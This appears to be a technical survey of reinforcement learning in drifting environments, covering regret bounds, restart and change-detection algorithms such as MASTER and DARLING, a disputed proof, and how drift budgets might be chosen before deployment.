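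In the shortest-path problem, drift in the kernel raises regret more than drift in the costs. With $C = 10$, one unit of kernel budget counts as much as 100 units of cost budget. Chen and Luo found this surprising, since a change in the kernel can shift the optimal value only about $C$ times as much as an equal change in costs. The extra factor appears because an adversary can hide a better option with a smaller change in the kernel than in the costs, so the same budget allows more blocks. Their algorithms therefore estimate costs and transitions separately and restart the two on different schedules.

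### Short runs and endless drift

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret over $T$ steps can't exceed $T$, and a bound above $T$ says nothing. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for RestartQ-UCB falls below $T$ only when

$$T > S\,A\,B\,H^3.$$

For 10 states, 5 actions, a budget of 10 and episodes of 20 steps, the bound falls below $T$ only after 4 million steps, and it takes 4 billion to fall to a tenth of $T$. An algorithm that matched the lower bound would reduce the 4 million to $SABH^2$, or 200,000. These are worst-case figures. An agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

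A longer run lowers the bound on average loss per step only if the drift slows over time. Machines keep wearing and traffic keeps changing, so the budget for two years is often about twice the budget for one. If the environment moves by $v$ per step on average, then $B = vT$, and the bound for RestartQ-UCB becomes $H(SAv)^{1/3}\,T$. Dividing by $T$ gives a bound on average loss per step that doesn't fall as $T$ grows, and for the same example it is informative only if $v$ is below 1 in 400,000. A better algorithm can't remove this problem, because, as Besbes and colleagues point out, their lower bound also grows in proportion to $T$ when the budget does.

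They also simulated a two-armed bandit with a budget of $3T^\beta$, for which the theory predicts regret of order $T^{(2+\beta)/3}$. With a fixed budget ($\beta = 0$), the measured exponent was 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. At $\beta = 0.5$ it was 0.92 instead of 0.83, and at $\beta = 0.9$ it was 1.00. The runs had at most 40,000 steps, probably too few to show the predicted rate with budgets that large.

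### Is the benchmark fair?

Dynamic regret is demanding because the benchmark changes with the environment. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) cites seasonal patterns, in which no single action stays best, as a reason to use such a benchmark.

In average-reward MDPs the benchmark is the sum of the $\rho_t^*$, where $\rho_t^*$ is the best long-run average reward if step $t$'s kernel and rewards stayed fixed. Cheung and colleagues use this sum because it can be divided into separate sums for separate stretches of the run, whereas the best achievable reward can't, since the state at the start of one stretch depends on the actions in the stretch before. Their Proposition 1, described in the first section, implies that no policy for the delivery agent can beat the sum by more than about 34,000 over a million steps, while the regret formula for SWUCRL2-CW gives 216,000. Measuring regret against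 the best achievable reward would therefore make little difference to that bound.

The sum can also be higher than any agent could earn. Suppose there are two states and a single action, with a reward of 1 whenever the agent stays where it is. The kernel sends the agent to the first state with probability 0.9 on even steps and 0.1 on odd steps. The agent would average 0.82 per step if either kernel were fixed, but it averages 0.18 when they alternate. Its dynamic regret is therefore 0.64 per step, even though it has no choice of action. The variation budget in this example is 2.4 per step, 1.6 for the kernel and 0.8 for the expected rewards. Under slow drift the gap can't be this large, because learning algorithms come close to the sum. Episodic MDPs avoid both difficulties, since an agent that knew every kernel could follow the best policy for each episode.

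*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) raises a deeper objection, which is that dynamic regret can depend on how the rewards are described. In one example, the first action succeeds with probability 0.8. The second has a success probability of either 0 or 1, decided by a fresh fair coin flip on every step. An agent can't predict the flips, so it does best by always taking the first action, which earns 0.8 per step on average. The benchmark uses the better action after each flip and averages 0.9, so even the best possible agent has an expected dynamic regret of $0.1T$. But the same rewards can be described by saying that the second action always succeeds with probability 0.5. Under that description nothing drifts, and the same agent has no regret.

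The variation budget is ambiguous in the same way, since it is about $T/2$ under the first description and zero under the second. If rain ruins the shortcut on one day in ten, at random, a modeller can treat the rain as noise within a fixed kernel or as a kernel that keeps changing. Liu and colleagues propose defining non-stationarity from the rewards alone, so that two environments an agent can't tell apart always fall into the same class. They also report that several algorithms built on the usual definition explore too much because they respond to changes that end before the agent can use them.

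### Drift that responds to the agent

All the upper bounds in the table assume that the environment's drift does not depend on the agent's actions. Chen and Luo, for instance, assume that the environment fixes all costs and kernels before learning starts. If the drift did depend on the agent's actions, dynamic regret would not be meaningful, because its benchmark uses the kernels that actually occurred, and a different policy would have led to different kernels.

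Suppose each trip along the shortcut permanently lowers its success probability by 0.001. An agent that always takes the safe route leaves the shortcut at 0.9. Its dynamic regret over a million trips is 300,000, yet it could have gained only about 45 more successes by using the shortcut before it became worse than the safe route. An agent that takes the shortcut until its success probability falls to 0.6, then switches to the safe route, gains those 45 successes and has no dynamic regret.

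Mao and colleagues consider a two-agent team of this kind, in which one agent runs RestartQ-UCB and the other adapts independently. They treat the partner's learning as drift and cap how often the partner changes its policy. The regret bound then compares the first agent with the best response to what the partner actually did. To compare the team with the best joint policy, they must also assume that a badly behaved partner can spoil only part of the reward. Even then, they guarantee only a fixed fraction of the best joint reward in the long run.

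### Kernels chosen by an adversary

If an adversary can choose a new kernel for every episode, the budget and the dynamic regret are both proportional to $T$. Researchers then use static regret instead, but that is also very hard to keep low. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) reviews results showing that regret must grow exponentially with the episode length if the learner sees only its own path through each episode. It also reports that the best policy may need to remember the whole episode so far. Against that benchmark, the best possible regret over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H K}$. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, this falls below the total reward only after more than $10^{31}$ episodes.

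The computation can remain hard even when the learner has more information. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) studies MDPs with a second player, whose policy changes the dynamics for the first. Suppose the learner knows the rules of the game and a list of roughly $H$ policies that the opponent chooses from, and sees the opponent's policy after each episode. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret of at most $K^{1-\delta}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for any fixed $\delta > 0$, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

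The proof in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) suggests where such difficulty comes from. It uses a game with two states at each step, which record whether a running count is odd or even. The opponent supplies a string of bits, and the learner chooses which ones to count. To choose well, the learner must find a secret subset of the bits from noisy reports of whether the subset's sum is odd or even. Researchers believe no efficient method exists for this problem.

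Several weaker goals remain within reach:

- **Fixed kernel, adversarial rewards.** *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* gives efficient algorithms for this case, with dynamic regret of order $\sqrt T$ when the rewards change little. The agent must see the whole reward function after acting, and similar policies must lead to similar states.
- **Full information and mixing.** *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) proves regret bounds for a learner that sees the complete kernel after each round, provided that the effect of the starting state fades. The bounds don't make the computation fast.
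- **Limited corruption.** If the kernel normally equals a fixed base kernel and the total deviation from it is $C_p$, the regret can be of order $\sqrt K + C_p$. This counts distance from the base, so a lasting change uses it up in every episode.
- **A few vulnerable steps.** Schlisselberg and colleagues let the adversary control the kernel at only $\Lambda$ steps of each episode, as when every message passes through one unreliable router.

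In the last case the regret is exponential only in $\Lambda$. The algorithm conditions on what happened at the vulnerable steps. Given those outcomes, the rest of the episode behaves the same way every time, so the algorithm can still combine data from different episodes. When the vulnerable steps are consecutive, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$. For 10 states and 5 actions, this drops below the maximum possible loss after about 2,500 episodes with one vulnerable step and 125,000 with two. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, the regret grows as $K^{2/3}$. The variation-budget bounds, by contrast, become useless if even one step is adversarial in every episode.

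Another option is to lower the benchmark to the best worst-case return, the target of robust planning. Schlisselberg and colleagues note that the hardness results led researchers to this approach, and Lim and colleagues' OLRM, from the previous section, also uses this benchmark.

### Rare disasters

Over a million steps, or 50,000 episodes of 20 steps each, an average loss of 0.1% per step adds up to a regret of 1,000. That could be 50 episodes in a row in which the agent earns nothing. The scale of the rewards also matters. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 late deliveries, fitting both into the range from 0 to 1 shrinks a late delivery to 0.001, and a regret bound of 1,000 then allows 1,000 crashes.

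*Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* changes what the regret measures. It replaces the expected return $\mathbb{E}[R]$ of an episode with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where a negative $\beta$ gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Consider a policy that earns 10 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Its expected return is 9.9, but with $\beta = -1$ its value is only 4.6, so the agent would prefer a certain 5. Restart algorithms still achieve regret with the usual powers, $B^{1/3}$ and $K^{2/3}$, and the best restart schedule doesn't depend on $\beta$.

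This caution makes the guarantee much weaker. The upper bounds contain a factor of $e^{|\beta|H}$, and the lower bound from the previous section is also exponential in $|\beta|H$. For ten-step episodes, the factor is about 22,000 at $\beta = -1$. It is only 2.7 at $\beta = -0.1$, but the policy with the 1% chance of failure then has a value of 9.83, hardly less than its expected return. The measure is also still a sum over episodes, and an episode in which the agent follows a disastrous policy because the kernel has just changed adds at most $H$ to the total.

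## What happens when the budget is unknown or wrong?

A learner that underestimates drift keeps old data too long, and one that overestimates it discards useful data. Keeping data too long usually does more harm. In the shortcut example, an estimate from the last $W$ trips has an error of up to about $vW + 1/\sqrt W$, where $v$ is the most the success probability can move per trip. A window tuned for $v = 0.00001$ holds about 1,357 trips. If $v$ is really 0.001, drift alone adds about 1.36 to the bound, which makes the bound useless because an estimated probability can't be off by more than 1. A window tuned for $v = 0.001$ holds about 63 trips. If $v$ is really 0.00001, the error bound is about 0.13, which is about three times the best achievable bound but still useful.

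The table gives the error bound for a badly tuned window as a multiple of the bound for the best one.

| Assumed rate of drift | Error bound, relative to the best window |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 33 |
| 100 times too low | 7.3 |
| 10 times too low | 1.9 |
| 10 times too high | 1.5 |
| 100 times too high | 3.1 |
| 1,000 times too high | 6.7 |

The same ratios apply to a variation budget, because the regret formula $WB + T/\sqrt W$ has the same shape. Suppose the shortcut's success probability drops once from 0.9 to 0.3 in a million trips, so the correct budget is 0.6. With that budget, the formula gives a loss of about 16,000 successes. The loss rises to about 50,000 with a budget 100 times too large (60) and about 117,000 with one 100 times too small (0.006). A user who is unsure of the budget should therefore guess high.

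A limit that is too low does more harm to a robust planner, because it makes the planner's guarantee false. For example, the pessimistic agent succeeded on 85% of its last 400 shortcut trips. With a rate limit of 0.0001 per trip, it calculates that the shortcut still succeeds with probability at least 0.74. If the real limit is 0.001, the probability could be as low as 0.38, below the safe route's 0.6. The methods below don't need a budget, but they all aim for low regret, and none provides a valid uncertainty set.

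The simplest of them is to pick settings that don't depend on the budget at all. Cheung and colleagues do this for SWUCRL2-CW, their optimistic sliding-window algorithm, with $W = S^{2/3}A^{1/2}T^{1/2}$ and a widening of $\eta = \sqrt{W/T}$. The regret is then of order

$$D_{\max}\,(B_r+B_p+1)\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4}.$$

Compared with the bound for a known budget, only the power of the budget changes, from 1/4 to 1. For the single drop in the delivery example, the formula rises from about 216,000 to 390,000. With a budget of 100 it would rise by a factor of 32. The bound exceeds $T$ once the budget is of order $T^{1/4}$, which is only about 32 for a million steps. (The paper also prints a simplified expression for $\eta$ that doesn't equal $\sqrt{W/T}$. With that expression the regret bound would grow in proportion to $T$, so the square root must be the intended one.)

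### Choosing the settings by trial and error

Cheung and colleagues' second method, Bandit-over-Reinforcement-Learning (BORL), treats the choice of settings as a bandit problem:

1. List some candidate pairs of window length and widening.
2. Divide the run into blocks of equal length.
3. At the start of each block, let a bandit algorithm pick a pair, and run SWUCRL2-CW from scratch with it.
4. At the end of the block, pass the total reward to the bandit algorithm, which adjusts its probabilities in favour of pairs that earned a lot.

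A pair that did well in one block may do badly in the next, because the environment drifts. Each block's starting state also depends on the agent's earlier actions. The top level therefore uses EXP3.P, a bandit algorithm whose guarantee holds even if an adversary sets the rewards in response to the algorithm's earlier choices.

If blocks last $L$ steps, this tuning adds regret of order $\sqrt{LT}$, because the top level makes $T/L$ choices that each affect up to $L$ in reward. Shorter blocks reduce this regret, but a block must be long enough to contain a good window. With $L$ of order $\sqrt T$, the added regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, which is no more than SWUCRL2-CW already has, so BORL's regret bound is of the same order as that of SWUCRL2-CW with the right budget.

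The cost of tuning becomes visible when the underlying algorithm is better. Mao and colleagues apply the same idea to their restart algorithm RestartQ-UCB, whose regret grows only as $T^{2/3}$. In the resulting Double-Restart Q-UCB, EXP3.P chooses how often to restart. The regret is of order

$$H(SAB)^{1/3}T^{2/3} + H^{3/4}T^{3/4},$$

where the second term is the cost of not knowing the budget. Mao and colleagues think this loss is unavoidable with this approach. For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a budget of 8, the second term overtakes the first only after about 26 trillion steps, so the worse exponent hardly matters in practice.

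A bigger practical problem is that the top level has little time to learn. Over a million steps with $H = 10$, Double-Restart Q-UCB uses 32 phases of about 3,160 episodes each and chooses among ten candidates. Its exploration formula makes it pick a candidate uniformly at random 60% of the time. Each phase also begins with a restart, so the agent learns from scratch 32 times even if the environment never changes.

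### MASTER

A learner could instead carry on until its rewards suggest that the environment has changed. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed MASTER, a wrapper that adapts many algorithms for fixed environments to drifting ones. For bandits and episodic MDPs, they stated a regret of order $\min\{B^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt T, \sqrt{(N+1)T}\}$, where $N$ is the number of sudden changes and factors that depend on the size of the problem are omitted. Even a learner that knows $B$ and $N$ cannot achieve better exponents.

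The underlying algorithm must meet two conditions when the environment is nearly fixed. At every step it must give an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, and its average loss per step over $t$ steps, measured against that estimate, must stay below a known function $\rho(t) \ge 1/\sqrt t$.

To keep checking actions that the agent has abandoned, MASTER starts new copies of the algorithm, of many lengths, at random times. It divides a block of $2^n$ steps into intervals of length $2^m$, for every $m$ from 0 to $n$, and starts a copy in each interval with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$. If $\rho(t) = 1/\sqrt t$ and the block has 1,024 steps, one copy covers the whole block, each of the 16 intervals of 64 steps gets a copy with probability 1/4, and each single step gets one with probability 1/32. The shortest copy that covers the current step chooses the action, and the others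 pause. Short copies can detect large improvements quickly, but longer copies are needed to detect small ones.

Two tests decide when to discard everything and start again:

- **Test 1** looks for improvements. It triggers if a copy finishes with an average reward well above the lowest estimate so far in the block. If the shortcut recovers while the agent is on the safe route, a fresh copy tries it and earns more than the old estimate of about 0.6.
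- **Test 2** looks for losses. It triggers if the average reward in the block so far is well below the average estimate, as when the shortcut the agent is using drops to 0.3.

Unlike BORL, MASTER doesn't restart on a fixed schedule of trial settings, but it has to store many copies of the algorithm and switch among them. Mao and colleagues criticise this as complicated and wasteful of memory.

### The dispute over MASTER

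"Well above" and "well below" turn out to be very demanding. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out when the tests can trigger. For a run of $T$ steps, the gap that Test 1 requires is at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\log(T/\delta)}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1. Over a million steps, however, Test 1 requires a gap of at least 15.6. The requirement falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion steps, even with the most favourable $\delta$. With the functions that Wei and Luo propose for a bandit with two actions, it takes at least 143 billion.

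Gerogiannis and colleagues state the limit of 1.24 billion steps for both tests. But Test 2 requires a gap only a third as large, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 80 million steps for that test. Below that, neither test can trigger, and MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random times. In simulated bandits with sudden changes, algorithms with standard change detectors consistently did better than MASTER.

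The regret bound has a similar problem. With its constants and logarithms written out, it is at least

$$24\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\log T\,(1+15\log T)\,\sqrt T,$$

which exceeds $T$ for every run of up to about $4\times10^{14}$ steps. MASTER is not alone in this, since Ortner and colleagues' restart bound also says nothing until about 300 billion steps. An engineer could lower the test thresholds by hand, but the theorem would then no longer apply.

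Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, went further and reported an error in the proof of the regret bound. The proof has to show that after an abandoned action improves, a copy long enough to expose the improvement will soon start. At the beginning of a block, MASTER in effect flips a biased coin for each possible starting point, and a copy starts wherever the coin succeeds. The proof counts the starting points before the first success and treats the flips as independent with a fixed success probability. But it counts only starting points that the block reaches before a test ends the block. Because a success can trigger a test, knowing that the block is still running changes the probability that a flip succeeded. Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that the proof uses the wrong probability, and doubt that there is an easy fix.

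The objection seems weaker than they suggest. If every success ended the block at once, a block still running at its tenth starting point must have had nine failures. But the tenth flip hasn't affected anything yet, so it still succeeds with its original probability. In general, whether a block is still running at a given step depends only on the flips for earlier starting points, so the proof can consider the starting points in order.

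A remaining complication is that the proof counts a starting point only if MASTER's estimate is already too low there, but a copy that starts at that step can change the estimate. This affects only the first such step in each nearly stationary stretch, so it looks repairable, though a repaired proof would have to spell this out. The argument in *DARLING* doesn't show that the bound is false.

If MASTER's bound holds, a learner in an episodic MDP can achieve regret of order $(SAB)^{1/3}H^{5/3}T^{2/3}$ without knowing the budget, according to Mao and colleagues. This matches the powers of $B$ and $T$ in RestartQ-UCB's bound with a known budget. If MASTER's bound doesn't hold, the fallback for general drift is Double-Restart Q-UCB, with its $T^{3/4}$ regret, and any later theorem that relies on MASTER's bound is also in doubt. Bandits are less affected because, according to Wei and Luo, 2019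 work by Auer and others achieves near-optimal regret there without prior knowledge.

### DARLING

DARLING (Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning) looks for changes in the rewards and the kernel themselves, whereas MASTER looks for their effect on the agent's reward. It is also a wrapper, and works with any good learning algorithm for fixed episodic MDPs:

1. In ordinary episodes, run the learning algorithm as usual.
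2. At regular intervals, insert a *probing episode*, in which the agent picks every action at random. Use the data only to detect changes.
3. For every combination of state, action and step, keep a list of the rewards from probing episodes. For each possible next state, keep a list of ones and zeros that records whether the agent moved there.
4. Whenever a list grows, test whether its average has shifted.
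5. If any test triggers, reset the learning algorithm and clear all the lists at the end of the episode.

In the experiments, step 4 used a *generalised likelihood ratio* test. For a list of $n$ entries, it tries every way of cutting the list in two, and reports a change if for some cut after entry $j$

$$j\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:j},\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-j)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{j+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n}) \;\ge\; \log\!\big(n^{3/2}/\delta_F\big).$$

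Here $\hat\mu$ is the average over the entries shown, $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities $x$ and $y$, and $\delta_F$ sets the rate of false alarms. With $\delta_F = 1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, as in the experiments, if the shortcut succeeded in 90 of 100 probes and its success probability then drops to 0.3, the test needs about 16 more probes to detect the change. It needs nearly 700 to detect a drop from 0.9 to 0.8, even after 1,000 earlier probes.

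The paper also proves the first lower bound for piecewise stationary episodic MDPs. With $N$ changes in $K$ episodes, every algorithm has regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3NK}$$

in some environment, or $H\sqrt{SANT}$ in terms of total steps. Like the lower-bound proofs for drift, this one divides the run into segments, each with a new problem to learn. In each segment the agent walks down a tree of states to a leaf, and then moves to a state that pays for the rest of the episode or to one that never pays. Nearly every choice gives even odds, but a particular action at a particular leaf and step does slightly better.

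DARLING's regret bound has the same form, apart from logarithms, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $N$. But the bound rests on two assumptions. Changes must be far enough apart for the algorithm to detect one and gather new data before the next. Random actions must also reach every state, at every step of an episode, with some minimum probability. Taken literally, the second assumption can't hold at the first step, when the agent is in a single given state. It is a strong condition even at later steps. In a combination lock, for example, random actions almost never reach the end.

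The lower bound's hard examples don't satisfy these assumptions, because their changes are too small for the probes to detect in time. The two bounds therefore have the same form but apply to different environments.

The probing schedule raises a further doubt, much like the one about MASTER's tests. After $k-1$ restarts, the theorem sets the fraction of probing episodes to

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sqrt{kSAH}}{2\sqrt K\,\log^2 K}.$$

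For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, this gives one probing episode in about 2,340 before the first restart, or about 21 in the whole run. Even if random actions reach all ten states equally often, a given combination of state, action and step comes up only once in 50 probing episodes. Collecting 16 observations of it would take about 800 probing episodes, or nearly two million episodes in all. By the same calculation, a run needs around 900 million episodes before it is longer than the detection delay. DARLING's guarantee therefore requires runs about as impractical as those MASTER's tests require.

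Yet in experiments, DARLING collected more reward than all its rivals in every setting, including under gradual drift, where it beat RestartQ-UCB. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it in ten environments, five tabular and five with linear features, for 50,000 episodes each. In the tests with sudden changes, the average number of changes ranged from about 9 to 659.

These results don't test the theory, because almost all the experiments violated its assumptions. The experiments used the theorem's probing schedule, so the probes alone can't have caught most of 659 changes. Part of DARLING's advantage may come from its learning algorithm, which in the tabular environments was UCB-MQ, a newer method than the Q-learning in RestartQ-UCB. The experiments support DARLING as a practical method, but they don't show how much the change detection contributes.

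The linear version avoids probing every state, which would be impossible if there were infinitely many. It needs only enough state-action pairs at each step for their features to span all $d$ dimensions. To find them, the theorem has the agent act at random after each restart for

$$32\,A\,d\,\log(128AHdK/p_m)$$

episodes, where $p_m$ is the minimum probability of reaching a useful pair. With 5 actions, 10 features, 10 steps per episode and $p_m = 0.05$, that is about 40,000 of the 50,000 episodes. In the experiments the researchers skipped this phase and picked suitable pairs directly.

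### Detection Augmented Learning for bandits

Detecting changes is easier in a bandit, because the agent can try any action at any time. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary bandit algorithm, a change detector and a schedule of forced trials. The method, DAL, doesn't have to try every action to detect any change. For example, if rewards depend linearly on $d$ features, $d$ well-chosen actions are enough.

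If changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart, DAL's regret is of the same order as the regret of a learner that restarts at exactly the right moments, plus the regret from the forced trials. DAL isn't given the number or size of the changes, but its guarantee depends on both. The paper also repeats the claim that MASTER's proof contains an error, but this isn't independent confirmation because the same research group made the original claim.

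In simulations of nine kinds of bandit problem, each with 50,000 rounds, DAL generally had lower regret than its rivals, some of which received information about the drift. But the simulated version differs from the one in the theorem. If the logarithms are natural, the theorem's schedule would force each of the chosen actions once at the start and then, in eight of the nine kinds of problem, not again for at least 52,000 rounds unless a restart came first. In the ninth, where the agent sees one of 1,000 possible contexts before each choice, the cycle lasts about 16,600 rounds. In problems with a finite number of actions, the simulated version therefore also ran DAL's tests on data from ordinary rounds. This can detect a drop in the reward of an action the agent is using, but an abandoned action that improves goes unnoticed until the bandit algorithm happens to try it.

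DAL's performance under gradual drift depended on how fast the drift was. The researchers let the hidden parameters of the reward function take small random steps, and compared DAL with WeightUCB, which gives old data less weight and was given the true amount of variation. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. As the steps grew larger, WeightUCB's regret fell below DAL's in two of the three types. Gerogiannis and colleagues explain that very slow drift looks almost stationary over the data an agent is using, so occasional restarts are enough. Under fast drift, the estimates become inaccurate before the detector has enough evidence to trigger a restart.

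### The price of not knowing

Even a perfect detector needs data, and collecting data on an abandoned action means giving up reward. Zhang measures this loss in noiseless bandits, where a single trial reveals an action's current reward exactly.

Suppose one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0.25, but at some unknown moment it may rise to 0.75 for good. A learner that knows nothing will change tries the second action once, loses 0.25 and never goes back. Without that knowledge, it has to decide how often to check. Over a million steps, the expected losses are roughly as follows:

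| Chance of checking at each step | Loss if nothing changes | Loss if the action improves early |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

Checking more often than 1 in 1,000 would mostly add to the loss from checking. Zhang proves that no strategy can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. The trade-off is the same for a temporary improvement if the learner knows that there will be at most one.

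It follows that a learner that doesn't know the budget must, in at least one environment, exceed the regret bound it could have had with the right budget by a factor of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$. Let $C$ be the factor by which the learner may exceed each bound. If nothing changes, a learner that knows the budget loses on the order of $A$, so one that doesn't can make only about $CA$ checks. Spread over $A$ actions and $T$ steps, these cover each action about once every $T/C$ steps, so it takes about that long to notice an improvement. When there is an improvement, a learner that knows the budget has a loss of order $\sqrt{AT}$, so $T/C$ can be at most about $C\sqrt{AT}$, which requires $C$ to be at least of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$.

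For two actions and a million steps, $(T/A)^{1/4}$ is about 27, but the constant in Zhang's proof is only 1/128. The theorem therefore shows how the penalty grows with the length of the run, but not how large it is at ordinary lengths.

This is consistent with the bounds claimed for MASTER and other methods that don't need a budget. Those bounds are for noisy rewards, where regret can be on the order of $\sqrt T$ even in a fixed environment. Checking for changes about once every $\sqrt T$ steps adds no more than that, so the extra regret from not knowing the budget isn't visible in a worst-case bound. It becomes visible when rewards have little noise and the environment turns out not to change, because a learner that knew the budget would then have had almost no regret.

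## Can a drift budget chosen before deployment be justified or checked?

Setting a drift budget before deployment means predicting how much the dynamics will change over the whole run. Past data can show that a proposed budget would have been too small, but not that it would have been large enough, because the transition kernel can change a great deal without affecting what the agent observes. Past data also can't rule out a sudden change at the next step. A budget therefore has to be justified partly by something other than data.

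### Where a budget might come from

Physics can limit how fast an environment changes. Lecarpentier and Rachelson argue that it would be unrealistic to let environments such as a glider's atmosphere or a vehicle's traffic change arbitrarily fast. They add that the limit should be defined over real time, not decision steps. This is a good argument that some limit exists, but it doesn't supply a number. To calculate one for the glider, an engineer would need a model of how much a change in the wind can alter the transition probabilities.

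The engineer must also assume that only slow changes will occur during the run. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, list motor friction and battery wear as gradual changes in a robot, and physical damage, a sensor upgrade or a completely new task as sudden ones. A physical rate limit gives only a loose budget, because it allows the environment to change at the maximum rate on every step. A limit of 0.0001 per step in L1 distance adds up to a budget of 100 over a million steps. With that budget, the formula gives a loss of about 70,000 successes for a sliding window on the shortcut, compared with 16,000 for a single drop from 0.9 to 0.3.

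Past variation is another possible source, if the future will be about as variable as the past. That can fail even when the outside world stays the same. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a phone app that sends medical interns suggestions to be more active. The longer interns receive messages, the less they may respond, and the effect may even turn negative. Variation recorded while the app sent a message one week in four would be a poor guide to an app that sends one every week. (A variation budget also normally assumes that drift doesn't respond to the agent, which habituation violates.)

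An expert might instead say that the city closes the shortcut at most three times a year. If the shortcut normally succeeds with probability 0.9, each closure and reopening uses 3.6 of the budget, so three use 10.8. This assumes that the expert has thought of every kind of change, and that the expert and the modeller agree on what counts as a change. For example, rain might ruin the shortcut on one random day in ten. An expert who regards this as ordinary noise would leave it out, but a modeller who treats each wet day as a new kernel would need a budget of about 118 a year for rain alone.

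Finally, a designer can work out the drift budget from the largest loss the project can tolerate. If the delivery firm can tolerate losing 2% of a million trips, the sliding-window formula allows the success probability to move by about 1.2 in total, enough to fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and back once. A robust planner can similarly calculate that the shortcut stays at least as good as the safe route unless its success probability falls by more than 0.3. Because these calculations assume nothing about the future, they provide no evidence about it. But they replace a question about a sum of L1 distances with one that somebody might be able to answer, such as whether the road is likely to fail more than once.

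Researchers rarely face this problem in published experiments because they usually create the drift themselves. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assumed a limit of 1 in their grid test. Zouitine and colleagues set theirs to 0.001 for every robot parameter. Musavi and colleagues gave their simulated rover the exact limits, and Iten and colleagues tuned their restart interval by hand. These are reasonable ways to test an algorithm, but an operator who doesn't control the drift can't use the first three methods, and tuning by hand requires trial runs with the same kind of drift as in deployment.

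### Variation that leaves no trace

Suppose a fair coin sets the shortcut's success probability before every trip, at either 0.8 or 1.0. The probability changes on about half of all trips, by 0.2 each time, which is 0.4 in L1 distance. Over a million trips, the total variation is about 200,000. But the agent sees only one outcome per coin flip, and each trip succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its records therefore have the same distribution as those from a shortcut that always succeeds with probability 0.9 and has zero total variation, so no statistical method can tell the two apart.

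The same is true of any MDP in which a new kernel is drawn at random at every step, independently of the past. The agent uses one row of each kernel once, so its experience has exactly the same distribution as it would under the average kernel.

Someone might still try to estimate the variation by dividing a log into blocks and adding up the differences between successive averages. For a constant success probability of 0.9 and a million trips, chance alone then produces the following estimates:

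| Trips per block | Estimated variation (L1) | True variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 677 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 0 |

The coin-flip shortcut produces the same estimates, although its true variation is about 200,000. So the method can greatly overestimate or underestimate the variation, and its estimate depends mostly on the block length.

The difficulty comes from having only one observation per kernel. If 100 drivers took the shortcut under each coin flip, about 20 would be late after one result and none after the other, so a few flips would be enough to distinguish this from a constant shortcut. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, note that some earlier methods estimate drift this way, from several samples of each distribution, but they describe estimating it from one sample of each as "often impossible".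 Two drivers per flip would be enough in principle, but it would take roughly 16,000 flips to detect the difference reliably, because both drivers would arrive on time 82% of the time, compared with 81% for a constant shortcut.

### Defining drift by what the agent can observe

Because of this kind of hidden variation, Liu and colleagues define non-stationarity from the rewards alone. They call a bandit stationary if the joint distribution of the rewards from any sequence of actions is the same whenever the agent takes those actions. The coin-flip shortcut is therefore stationary.

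They also propose measuring regret against a different benchmark, the action with the highest expected reward given only the past rewards of all actions, including those the agent didn't take. The benchmark for dynamic regret is instead chosen with knowledge of the current reward distribution.

One of their examples shows the difference. The first action always succeeds with probability 0.8. The second has a success probability of 0 or 1, and at each step there is a chance $q$ that a fair coin sets it afresh. The benchmark for dynamic regret averages 0.9 per step for every $q$. For the benchmark that knows only the past, the calculation is short. If the second action would have succeeded last time, it succeeds again with probability $1-q/2$, and otherwise with probability $q/2$. The average is therefore

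$$\tfrac12\max\{0.8,\ 1-q/2\} + \tfrac12\max\{0.8,\ q/2\}.$$

This is 0.9 when the second action never changes, 0.85 at $q = 0.2$, and 0.8 once $q$ reaches 0.4. From there on, the action changes too quickly for knowledge of the past to help, and the benchmark no longer includes any gain from tracking the changes.

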